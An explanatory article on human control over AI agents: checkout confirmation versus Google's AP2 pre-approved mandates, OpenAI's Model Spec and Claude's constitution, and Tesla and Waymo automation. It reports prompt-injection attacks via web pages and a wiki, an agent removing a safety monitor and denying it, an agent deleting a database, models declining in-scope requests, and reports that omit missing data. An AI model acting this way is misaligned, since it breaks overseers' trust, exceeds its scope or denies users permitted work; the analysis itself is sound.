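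The check's default rules can also change. In March they blocked pushes straight to a project's main branch, because these skip the usual review by a colleague. The current documentation lists such pushes as allowed. A team that wants a person to approve changes to the main branch can protect it on the server, where the limit applies even if the check allows the push.

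## Agents that browse and buy: confirmation at checkout or permission in advance

An agent's purchase can be harder to undo than its changes to code, which a programmer can usually reverse. A shopper whose agent buys the wrong concert ticket, for example, may not get the money back. Some shopping agents therefore browse alone but ask for the buyer's approval before they pay. Others would pay while the buyer is away, within limits the buyer has signed in advance. The two designs catch different mistakes, even on a request as simple as running shoes in size 42, for under 120 euros, this week.

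### An agent that pauses before it pays

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It used its own browser on a remote computer, reading pages from screenshots and clicking and typing. At launch, OpenAI told users "you're always in control", because the agent asked permission before consequential actions and users could interrupt it or take over. OpenAI has since withdrawn the agent, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs users to ChatGPT Work, which has a similar "cloud browser".

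According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user before finalising anything that affected the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. The agent could search shops, choose a pair of shoes and add them to the basket without asking. It would stop before placing the order so the buyer could check the size and total, then approve the order or ask for another pair. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some tasks, including gambling and bank transfers.

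When the agent was working somewhere sensitive, such as an email or bank account, a feature called Watch Mode required the user to watch. It paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation, and it stayed on for the rest of the task. The user took over the browser to enter a password, and the agent captured no screenshots until the user handed back control.

The cloud browser relies less on the user watching. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* doesn't mention Watch Mode, and says a task can continue after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website. It also pauses for sign-ins and for actions that are hard to reverse or create a financial or legal commitment. Users can let ChatGPT approve websites itself, or allow all websites, which OpenAI advises against. With either setting, ChatGPT still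 asks for confirmation before a payment.

At a sign-in page, a separate model checks for signs of phishing, and the user types the password into a form that the agent's model can't see. The browser then stays signed in until the session expires, so the agent can use the same shop account in a later task without the user entering the password again.

Users can still take over, and ChatGPT prompts them to when it gets stuck. But MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reported mixed results in August 2026. The cloud browser sometimes prompted the reviewer to take over when its controls were frozen or the login panel hadn't appeared, but on an iPhone the reviewer took over and solved a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to block automated visitors.

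### How often the agent asks

OpenAI has tested how often its models ask for confirmation when they should:

| Type of action | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial transactions | 100% | 100% |
| High-stakes messages | 99.9% | 98% |
| Changes to permissions, such as who can open a document | 100% | Not reported |
| General score | 91% | 94% |

The scores for payments are encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't report how many cases it tested. If an agent asked correctly in 100 out of 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 3%. The 91% is probably too low, because the test counted many correct responses as failures. The two columns may come from different sets of cases, so they don't establish a trend.

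Unnecessary questions also don't lower the scores. An agent that asked before every click would get 100%, but its user would soon stop reading the questions. Even a well-timed confirmation may not help, since people in Yan's experiment often approved actions that went beyond what they had asked for.

In Claude Code, the harness can hold a command until someone approves it. This is harder with a browser agent, which mostly clicks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Software that receives only the position of a click can't easily distinguish "show more photos" from "place order", so the model has to recognise when its next click will spend money.

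OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to follow a confirmation policy given in their standing instructions. OpenAI can therefore update the policy quickly, and developers can adapt it to their own products. But the policy is an instruction, so it has the weaknesses that Lemkin and Yue discovered. A malicious web page can also attack the same model that is supposed to ask the user for confirmation.

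OpenAI tested such attacks separately in 2025. In the visual browser, ChatGPT agent's model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions on web pages, but resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch and leak private data. The tests ran without the product's automatic monitors and other protections, so attacks on the full product would probably have succeeded less often.

Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gives its user fewer chances to intervene than ChatGPT agent did, because it is hard to steer until it finishes.

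In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement compared the company's models with Anthropic's on computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The failure rate was 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI designed the test and ran the models without the confirmation policy that its customers normally get, so the figures compare models, not finished products. Adding auto-review reduced Sol's rate from 22% to 4.3%, nearly as large an improvement as replacing Sol with Astra.

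### Google's protocol for permission in advance

An agent that has to ask its user before buying a pair of shoes may miss the sale if the price drops at three in the morning. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is a set of technical rules that would let agents, shops and payment companies handle such a purchase without asking the user at that moment. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Other parties have to check whether the agent may make a purchase, using ordinary code instead of a language model.

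The buyer gives permission through mandates, digital records with a cryptographic signature that exposes any later change. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet that holds the buyer's card details, checks the payment mandate, which covers the money, before it releases a payment token. A card network may also check the payment mandate, and the merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this purchase. The price limit is in the payment mandate, so the merchant doesn't learn from the checkout mandate how much the buyer was willing to pay.

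When the buyer is present, a purchase under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* typically follows these steps:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the final checkout, including the items and the price.
2. An approval screen, for example in a wallet app, shows the buyer the goods and the payment. No language model may control this screen.
3. The buyer confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both mandates for this exact purchase.
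4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the basket and sends the token to its payment processor.
6. The processor checks the token and handles the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts.

When the buyer is present, confirming the agent's purchase closely resembles an ordinary online checkout, which AP2's designers say could often be used instead. The change is larger when the buyer is absent, because the buyer approves limits before the agent has chosen anything.

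The agent first states its interpretation of the buyer's request. The buyer then signs "open" mandates, which set limits on the purchase instead of naming a particular basket. Only this agent's cryptographic key can activate them. When the agent later finds a suitable basket, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase and presents them with the open ones. The merchant checks the basket against the limits on goods, and the credential provider checks the payment against the limits on money. If either can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the actual basket.

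These checks are less independent if one company runs the agent, the approval screen and the wallet, as AP2 allows. AP2 also lets the agent's developer sign mandates with its own key after the buyer consents, as long as the agent can't use that key. Merchants then have to trust that the developer got the buyer's consent.

### Which mistakes a mandate prevents

Suppose the buyer asks for the shoes on Monday. AP2's standard limit on goods is a list of product codes, not a description such as "running shoes, size 42", so the agent has to search before it can fill in the checkout mandate. It finds six suitable models, lists the codes for their size 42 versions, sets the quantity to one and names the shops that sell them. The payment mandate sets a maximum of 11,999 cents and requires payment by Sunday. The buyer approves both mandates and leaves.

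On Thursday, one pair drops from 135 euros to 112. Delivery costs 5 euros, so the total is 117 and the purchase goes through. Other purchases could turn out differently:

| What goes wrong | Does the mandate prevent it? |
|---|---|
| The total with delivery is 123 euros | Yes, the credential provider refuses |
| The agent tries to pay next Monday | Yes, the credential provider refuses |
| The agent adds socks to the basket | Yes, the merchant refuses |
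| The agent picks size 41 | Only if the list has no codes for size 41 |
| The shoes arrive a week late | No |
| The agent buys a pair from each of two shops | Not reliably |
| The shoes are uncomfortable, or a better pair cost 80 euros | No |

The buyer may not be able to check the size. In one of AP2's examples, the product code includes the shoe size, but the title next to it is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". If the approval screen showed only titles, the buyer couldn't spot a size 41 on the list, and the merchant would treat the wrong size as authorised.

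A request for delivery "this week" is a problem because AP2's standard limits cover the payment date but not the delivery date. Developers can define new limits, including one on delivery, but a merchant whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat the purchase as failing it. The price limit also has to use the right unit. AP2 specifies whole cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If a wallet read a limit of 11,999 cents as 11,999 euros, the limit would be a hundred times too high.

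To prevent duplicate purchases, AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless the earlier attempt failed. This rule depends on the agent's own software to follow it, and credential providers may refuse a duplicate but aren't required to. The price limit wouldn't stop a duplicate either, because two pairs at 117 euros would each be under it. AP2 also has a limit on total spending, which is meant for mandates that allow repeated purchases.

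No mandate can prevent a poor choice within its limits. A malicious web page might persuade the agent to buy the worst of the six pairs, and the purchase would still pass every check. AP2's designers acknowledge this and argue that the limits cap the damage, in this case to 119.99 euros for one pair on the list. A shorter list gives more protection, but listing only one model means the buyer has already done most of the choosing. If the list runs to forty codes, the buyer probably hasn't read them before approving it. Confirmation at checkout is better here, because the buyer can reject a pair for a reason they never mentioned, such as its colour.

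If the shoes are uncomfortable, the buyer needs a good returns policy or a legal right to cancel. The mandates and receipts provide evidence of what the buyer approved, but AP2 doesn't settle how to resolve a dispute. The evidence could count against the buyer, since the merchant can show that the shoes were on the approved list.

### What consumers would hand over

Surveys suggest that few consumers want an agent to make purchases on its own. In a January survey of 322 US consumers, Gartner (2026) found that 31% would let AI narrow their choices of household supplies, and 28% their choices of personal electronics. At most 11% would let AI make the purchase decision in any category, and willingness was highest in lower-stakes categories such as household supplies and personal care. With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 31% is about five percentage points, so the difference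 between household supplies and electronics could be due to chance.

Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports on an April 2026 survey of online adults in the US, UK and Canada. Three-quarters were uncomfortable with an agent completing and paying for a purchase on its own, even if they could set spending limits and rules beforehand. AP2 offers essentially this arrangement when the buyer is absent. Respondents wanted to approve purchases, and some were comfortable with an agent filling a shopping cart, which fits a design that pauses at checkout. They also expected the AI platform to take responsibility for a mistaken purchase. Forrester's public summary doesn't give the sample size.

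Both firms sell research and advice to businesses. They presented the surveys as their own and named no outside sponsor. Gartner used its results to advise marketers to invest in tools for research and comparison instead of fully autonomous shopping agents.

People's answers about a product they haven't tried are also a weak guide to what they will do later. Forrester compares agent payments with Apple Pay. It took more than a decade before one in four of the US online adults Forrester surveyed had used Apple Pay for a purchase in the previous three months.

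Experience with current tools may not reassure people either. In a separate Gartner survey of 846 US consumers in late 2025, 54% of those who had used AI for a recent purchase said they had to double-check everything it told them, and 62% said its information wasted their time. Gartner doesn't report how many respondents had used AI this way. Someone who has to check everything a tool says has little reason to let it pay unsupervised.

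### What people can use at the end of 2026

Confirmation at checkout is now available to some users. OpenAI offers the cloud browser in supported regions on all paid plans except Go. At first, OpenAI told users to keep to public websites that required no sign-in or payment, and it added sign-ins in August. Some shops block automated browsers, so the buyer may still have to place the order. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents that operate a computer were still not mainstream, two years after Anthropic introduced its first one.

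Permission in advance is at an earlier stage than confirmation at checkout. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported Google's protocol, AP2, at its launch. But the first version covered only purchases made with the buyer present. Google added purchases made without the buyer present in April 2026, when it donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards.

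A FIDO working group is reviewing AP2 alongside a related framework from Mastercard, according to PYMNTS, so the rules may still change. It's unclear how many real purchases have used AP2, and although 60 firms support it, their customers can't necessarily use it. To buy the shoes overnight with a mandate, the buyer would need an agent, a shop and a payment provider that all support the version of AP2 for absent buyers.

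## Rules that tell a model when to stop and ask

If a shopping agent pauses before a payment only because its developer trained it to ask, people's control over the payment depends on the model's behavior. Several companies now publish documents describing the behavior they want, including OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and a rulebook Microsoft published in September 2026. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that there is little independent guidance on how to write such documents.

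OpenAI released the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version is built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also calls the model "GPT". In the October version of the previous year, OpenAI (2025) called the AI assistant "fundamentally a tool" and usually preferred the word "assistant" to "agent", which it said people sometimes use for more autonomous systems. This wording didn't limit what the assistant could do, since the same document explained how it should book flights and delete emails.

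### Whose instructions count

The Spec gives every instruction a level of authority. In a hotel-booking app built on an OpenAI model, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Who writes the instruction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec; nobody can override it | Stay within the agreed scope |
| System | OpenAI, for a particular product or group of users | Take extra care with users under 18 |
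| Developer | The company that built the app | Offer only our partner hotels |
| User | The traveller | Find me the cheapest room |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as a weak default | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Anyone whose text the agent reads along the way | Forward the last ten emails |

The model should follow every instruction that doesn't conflict with a higher-level one, so this traveller gets the cheapest room at a partner hotel. A later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, so if a traveller types "book it" and then "stop", the model should stop. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing.

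Instructions on a web page normally have no authority over an agent, a rule meant to protect against prompt injection. But users sometimes want an agent to follow a page. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to carry out the security instructions on a company wiki, where an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. Because the user told the assistant to follow the page, the order of authority doesn't determine whether it should follow the added instruction. The assistant is supposed to notice that the instruction makes no sense as a security measure and ask before changing anything.

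Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with its predecessor and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

### The agreed scope

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added two principles for agents in September 2025, after it released ChatGPT agent. One concerns the scope of the agent's work, and the other concerns its side effects.

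OpenAI compares the scope to the document that sets out what a consultant will do for a client. It covers which smaller goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it has to pause. The October 2025 version made staying within the scope a root rule, with no exceptions even for an action that seems to be in the user's interest. A model that needs a wider scope has to ask for it. Every scope also needs an expiry time, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. Any agent the model delegates to has to keep to the same limits. According to Mowshowitz, the 2026 version adds that the model shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly.

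The Spec also warns that asking about trivial actions leads to approval fatigue. OpenAI uses examples to show where the line falls:

- **Proceed.** A user has switched on automatic changes in a coding app and asks for a memory leak to be fixed. The assistant edits the code without asking, because the setting has already defined the scope.
- **Ask.** A user wants a business trip to London and says to book everything through a saved travel account. The assistant first lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours.
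- **Leave it alone.** A user is having trouble with a colleague. The assistant can suggest what to say, but must never contact the colleague on its own initiative.

The London question is a good one because the user never mentioned a budget. But the assistant made up the $4,000 figure, and a user who skims the list and answers "yes" authorises that spending.

The principle on side effects covers payments, emails, deletions and the sharing of private data. The model should prefer actions that are easy to reverse, make backups, try a dry run where it can and record what it did. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional emails. The assistant proposes to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The second proposal questions an explicit instruction, but it's hard to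 object to because archiving clears the inbox just as well and the user can still insist on deletion.

In October 2026 OpenAI moved this principle from root to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but relays an argument from Anthropic's Claude Opus that the change makes no practical difference, because users could already authorise side effects. It may still matter, because in the 2025 version developers could also override user-level rules, and users might never see the developer's instructions. If that is still true, the company behind a booking app could tell the model to stop preferring refundable fares without the traveller knowing.

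The new version also has a section on oversight, which requires the model to support people's attempts to correct it or shut it down, make its actions easy to follow, and report any sign that it is misaligned or that its oversight has been compromised. Elsewhere OpenAI describes a problem that no ranking of authority can solve. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases its user didn't foresee, while one that "privately decides" what the user really wants takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they may regret it, but it can't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

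### What Claude's constitution asks

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a crucial part of training and says that Claude may not always live up to it. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, because it hopes a model that understands those reasons will handle unforeseen situations better. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions for the most dangerous cases.

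The constitution says that waiting for a person can slow long tasks significantly, and that Claude should look for ways to reduce the delay, such as asking a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to reverse. A pause is most likely to be worth the time just before a destructive action. When something blocks the work, such as a failed test or a refused permission, Claude should be wary of reasoning that concludes a safeguard doesn't apply or the situation isn't real. It can simply report that it sees no way to do the task as specified.

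Accepting correction ranks above Claude's other values, including its own view of what is ethical. Claude may object, propose an alternative or decline to take part, but it shouldn't lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist being retrained or shut down. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could end up with mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it, and people can repair this only if the model lets them. Anthropic also wants Claude to be cautious about acting alone because it often sees only part of a situation, can't easily check what it is told, and may be talking to someone trying to deceive it.

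Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action and the constitution as a description of character, and thinks the October update widened the gap between the two. In the earlier article *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected both to relying purely on rules and to assuming that AI systems are only tools.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's rules. Published rules let outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a bug or intended. Also, a more intelligent model doesn't necessarily know which trade-offs people want, so "be helpful and safe" would leave those decisions to the model. The second reason is strong where people disagree about values. It matters less for deleting files, where nearly everyone wants the same thing and the difficulty is recognising when to stop and ask. OpenAI partly concedes this by listing respect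 for the agreed scope and avoiding bad surprises among the skills and dispositions that rules alone may not capture.

### "Clean up my desktop"

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec mentions that an assistant could misunderstand a request to clean up a desktop and delete every file. The desktop might hold 140 items, including screenshots, old installers, a half-finished tax return and a folder of photos that belong to the user's partner.

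Under the Spec, the model should assume that the user wants roughly what most people would want, and should avoid trivial questions. It can put the screenshots in one folder without asking, and state its assumptions, because moving files is easy to reverse if it keeps a list of where each one was. Moving files still carries some risk, since a spreadsheet may stop working if it draws on a file that has moved. Before deleting any installers, the model should list the ones it thinks are unwanted and wait for an answer.

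Claude would probably do much the same. Under the constitution, it should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, and consider the request's purpose and the standards the person would take for granted. Someone who wants a tidy desktop assumes the tax return won't be deleted. Claude could sort the screenshots while it waits for an answer about the installers.

The two documents are more likely to diverge if the user replies "just delete everything". Both would have the model warn about the tax return but leave the choice to the user, since the return is their own. The photos are harder because deleting them affects someone else. The Spec tells the model to keep disruption to other people small, so the model should raise the problem or offer to move the folder elsewhere. But the 2025 version also forbids the model to act as an enforcer of morality, so it has little basis for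 refusing a legal deletion if the user insists. The constitution gives Claude more room to decline on ethical grounds. A user who wants a predictable tool may prefer OpenAI's approach, while the partner may prefer Anthropic's.

### How far models follow the rules

OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. Its March 2026 article gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the wrong thing, no training covers every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports an example from the week before the October update, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

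Models do well when the rule is clear and someone has just stated it. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tests models on 47 scenarios based on the legal duties of people who act on behalf of others. A model that had been told its duties almost always asked for confirmation when the scenario required it. It also sometimes declined requests within its scope, citing doubts about authorisation that nothing in the scenario justified. There are too few scenarios to estimate how often either behaviour occurs in use, but they show that a model can pass a test of asking and still be too hesitant to do its job.

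OpenAI's own test, Model Spec Evals, uses a small number of scenarios to check as many of the Spec's statements as possible. The company interprets the results as real and broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though a small part of the difference comes from judging older models by newer rules. A few scenarios can't cover the unusual situations that training also misses. The results also reflect real use only if models behave the same way in tests. A root rule in the Spec addresses this by requiring models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation. But it is hard to test whether a model obeys that rule if the model can tell it is being tested.

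Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty under the new Spec includes being truthful about what the model knows and does. People who review an agent's work afterwards depend on this, and the agent that denied removing the safety monitor fell well short of it. A report can also mislead without containing anything false. If an agent totaling a year's expenses can't find the file for March, it might add up the other eleven months and report a total without mentioning March, and every number in the report may be correct. An improper action usually leaves a trace, such as an email in the sent folder, but here the reviewer has to notice that a month is missing.

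### How much to leave to the model

There is a good case for training models to stop and ask. The model reads both the request and the files, so it is the only part of the product that can notice in time that "clean up" has two meanings and ask the user which one they intended. A mail server can refuse every deletion, but it can't detect that ambiguity. Good questions also make other protections work better. Claude Code's automatic check made far fewer errors on requests that stated their limits, and asking would prompt users to state many of those limits. Training also covers situations that nobody has written a setting for.

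The case against relying on a model to stop and ask is that it uses the same judgement to decide what to do and whether to ask. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database treated the deletion as a way to fix a problem, so it had no reason to stop. A new model or a new version of the rules can also change when the model asks, without users noticing. The model may also lose track of the scope it agreed to if that part of the conversation is cut. OpenAI's 2025 Spec acknowledges that ChatGPT truncates long conversations, and that users may not know which parts the model can still see.

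The Spec itself contains a partial remedy. It recommends recording each scope in a structured form, with fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, so that the platform can check and enforce it. Applied to the London trip, that would take several of the terms out of the model's hands:

| Term | Could software outside the model enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Spend no more than $4,000 | Yes, with a limit on the card |
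| Finish within 24 hours | Yes, if the agent's access expires |
| Pay only from the saved travel account | Yes, if it has no other means of payment |
| Stay near Canary Wharf | Only if someone defines "near" |
| Prefer non-stop flights | No, because the model has to weigh this against price and timing |

A mistake about the flights wastes a few hours of the traveller's time, but a mistake about money could cost thousands of dollars if the card has no limit. It therefore makes sense to leave the flights to the model's judgement and enforce a limit on spending, even if the model nearly always asks before it overspends. Honest reporting is harder to enforce from outside. No field in the record can guarantee that a model will mention that it never found the March file, so whoever relies on the total has to count the months in the folder.

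## Car names and control: Tesla's Autopilot and Waymo's remote staff

Few people will read a Model Spec or a constitution before they use an agent. Most will guess from the product's name and advertising how closely they have to watch it. Carmakers sell systems that steer and brake but need constant supervision, under names ranging from "Driving Assistant Plus" to "Autopilot", so researchers have studied such guesses in drivers.

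### Who has to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The table is based on *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that US insurers fund.

| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't cope |
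|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | The person is already driving |
| 1 | Person, with help on one part, such as speed | Person | Person |
| 2 | System steers and controls speed under supervision | Person | Person, at any moment |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when the system asks or fails |
| 4 | System, in certain places or conditions | System | System, by stopping safely |
| 5 | System, everywhere | System | System |

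The person's job changes most between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car may steer correctly for an hour, but the driver still has to watch the road and notice the first mistake. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching, as long as they are ready to take over when the car alerts them.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California’s Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025). Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also requires constant supervision, so it is Level 2 too, despite its name. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, describes its cars as Level 4. A person in either company's car may go twenty minutes without touching the controls, but only the person in the Tesla has to watch for hazards.

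### What drivers infer from a name

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, analysed a 2018 telephone survey of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers gave each driver two of five system names, chosen at random, and asked whether certain activities would be safe with each system on. They didn't name the carmaker or describe the system. All five names belonged to Level 2 systems: Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPilot Assist, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus, and Traffic Jam Assist, which both Audi and Acura used.

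Of the drivers who heard the name "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name. "Autopilot" also had the highest share for every other activity in the survey, including texting, reading a book and looking at the scenery. Some 6% thought it would be safe to nap, compared with 3% for the other names. Each name got about 800 answers, so a gap of 15 percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

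Autopilot's fame is a more likely explanation. Many respondents probably knew that Autopilot was Tesla's, so news reports and videos could have shaped their answers as much as the name did. Few of them had driven a car with a Level 2 system.

The plainer names also misled some people, with as many as a third thinking hands-off driving was safe under one of them. That answer was defensible for Super Cruise, because Cadillac's system didn't warn drivers who let go of the wheel and used a camera to check that they were looking ahead. Drivers who relied on names alone would have trusted Autopilot more than Super Cruise for hands-off driving, even though only Autopilot, of the two, required hands on the wheel.

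A name can also give drivers the right idea about one part of driving and the wrong idea about another. In *Drivers’ Perceptions of Functionality Implied by Terms Used to Describe Automation*, an online sample of drivers rated 13 terms from 1 (the human driver is entirely responsible) to 7 (the vehicle is entirely responsible). They rated steering, speed and monitoring separately, and several terms implied something different from their technical definitions. At Level 2, a driver who correctly believes that the car steers may wrongly conclude that it also does the monitoring.

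According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Transportation, researchers in a later experiment randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of training on the same Level 2 car. One emphasised the driver's responsibility and the system's limits, while the other emphasised the system's capabilities and how much work it would save. Participants received the training in print, on video or in person, and answered questions about the system before driving the car on a Maryland highway.

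In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), the AAA Foundation concluded that subtle differences in information about such a system can strongly influence what consumers expect from it. Both groups in the study learned about the same car, so Tesla's fame can't explain the result. The Foundation also advises that materials be balanced as well as technically accurate, since a brochure can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

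### From belief to behaviour

What people tell an interviewer about the safety of texting under Autopilot may not match what they do when driving. Crashes provide some evidence of behaviour. In March 2019 a driver in Florida died when a Tesla Model 3 went under a tractor-trailer. Autopilot was on, and the car hadn't detected the driver's hands on the wheel. IIHS reported the same about earlier crashes in California and Florida.

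These crashes show that some people drive with their hands off the wheel, but they don't show that the name caused this. Drivers may stop paying attention after months of correct steering, whatever the system is called, much as people stop reading permission prompts. To separate the two causes, researchers could give drivers the same system under different names and record where they look over several weeks.

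Owners also learn from the car itself. In KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*, one said that drivers who don't keep both hands on the wheel get a "strike". But drivers who know they are responsible can still miss when they need to steer, because dashboards don't always make it clear. In another IIHS study, 80 volunteers watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a Mercedes-Benz with a Level 2 system. Most of those without training struggled to identify when the car had stopped keeping itself in its lane. A short introduction to the icons helped many of them, though they often still couldn't explain why lane-keeping had stopped.

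### California's case against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began examining Tesla's marketing in May 2021 and filed its first charges in July 2022, according to WardsAuto. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) points out that the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published this marketing, and still couldn't in December 2025.

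Tesla's main defence was that it had warned drivers. In a February 2024 filing, it wrote that it "repeatedly and explicitly" tells customers that its cars aren't autonomous and need active supervision. Newswav's *Tesla faces ban from selling cars in California* reported that Tesla's lawyers told the hearing no reasonable consumer could be misled. The DMV replied that disclaimers elsewhere don't excuse a misleading term in a prominent place, according to Trellis' *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla’s Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims*.

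Teoh's survey supports the DMV's concern about "Autopilot" but can't settle the dispute, because respondents heard the name without any of Tesla's warnings. The AAA Foundation's experiment suggests that careful information changes what people expect, which helps Tesla's case to the extent that buyers read it, but someone who borrows the car may know only the name. The "no action required" claim was harder to defend than either name because it described the driver's role incorrectly.

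The two sides also disagreed about whether customers had complained. A DMV representative said at the hearing that Tesla owners had complained about the features, while Tesla wrote after the decision that "not one single customer came forward". Both could be true if none of those owners testified. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that nobody was misled, because drivers with a false belief have no reason to complain until it causes trouble.

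After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found both names misleading. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) reports the judge's view that Tesla had been deliberately ambiguous, following "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers. The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state for 30 days. On 16 December the DMV adopted the findings but permanently put the manufacturing suspension on hold, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would begin.

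In February, the California DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It has also challenged the ruling in court on free-speech grounds, according to Briefly's *Tesla Appeals California Autopilot Ruling on First Amendment Grounds*.

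The newer name, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", puts the driver's duty beside the claim it qualifies, which is better than leaving it to the manual. But some drivers may still pay more attention to "Full Self-Driving" than to the word in brackets. Teoh's survey didn't include either version of the name. California required changes only to advertising, so drivers still have to watch the road as before.

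### A driverless car with people behind it

Nobody sits in the driver's seat of a Waymo taxi, so "driverless" is accurate, but the company employs people who help its cars remotely. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about such staff. The published replies include letters from Waymo and Tesla, and *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from a driverless-truck company.

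According to Waymo's letter, the car starts the exchange with a remote assistant. If a parked lorry blocks its lane, for example, the car sends a request, and the system finds an available assistant with the right training, who might suggest a path around the lorry. The car keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the problem before an answer arrives. If it receives a suggestion, it checks the path against current conditions and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path. The assistant then moves on to a request from another car.

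Some requests are simpler, such as checking whether a car is clean or empty. A specialised US team deals with collisions, the police and towing. Waymo's assistants don't watch the cars between requests, so they are neither "in the loop" for every decision nor "on the loop" as supervisors. They also can't drive the cars remotely. The closest Waymo comes to this is a tool that lets a trained employee prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph onto the shoulder of a fast road. As of February, Waymo had used it only in training.

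The staff of Tesla's robotaxi service have more control than Aurora's staff, who can only advise. As a last resort, Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph once it has nearly stopped.

Advising a car remotely is safer than driving it remotely, partly because of network delay. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A remote driver would have to wait for the picture to arrive and then for the command to reach the car. If each takes 250 milliseconds, a car at 35 mph travels about eight metres during the two delays, not counting the driver's reaction time. With remote assistance, the car can still brake for a cyclist while the assistant is thinking.

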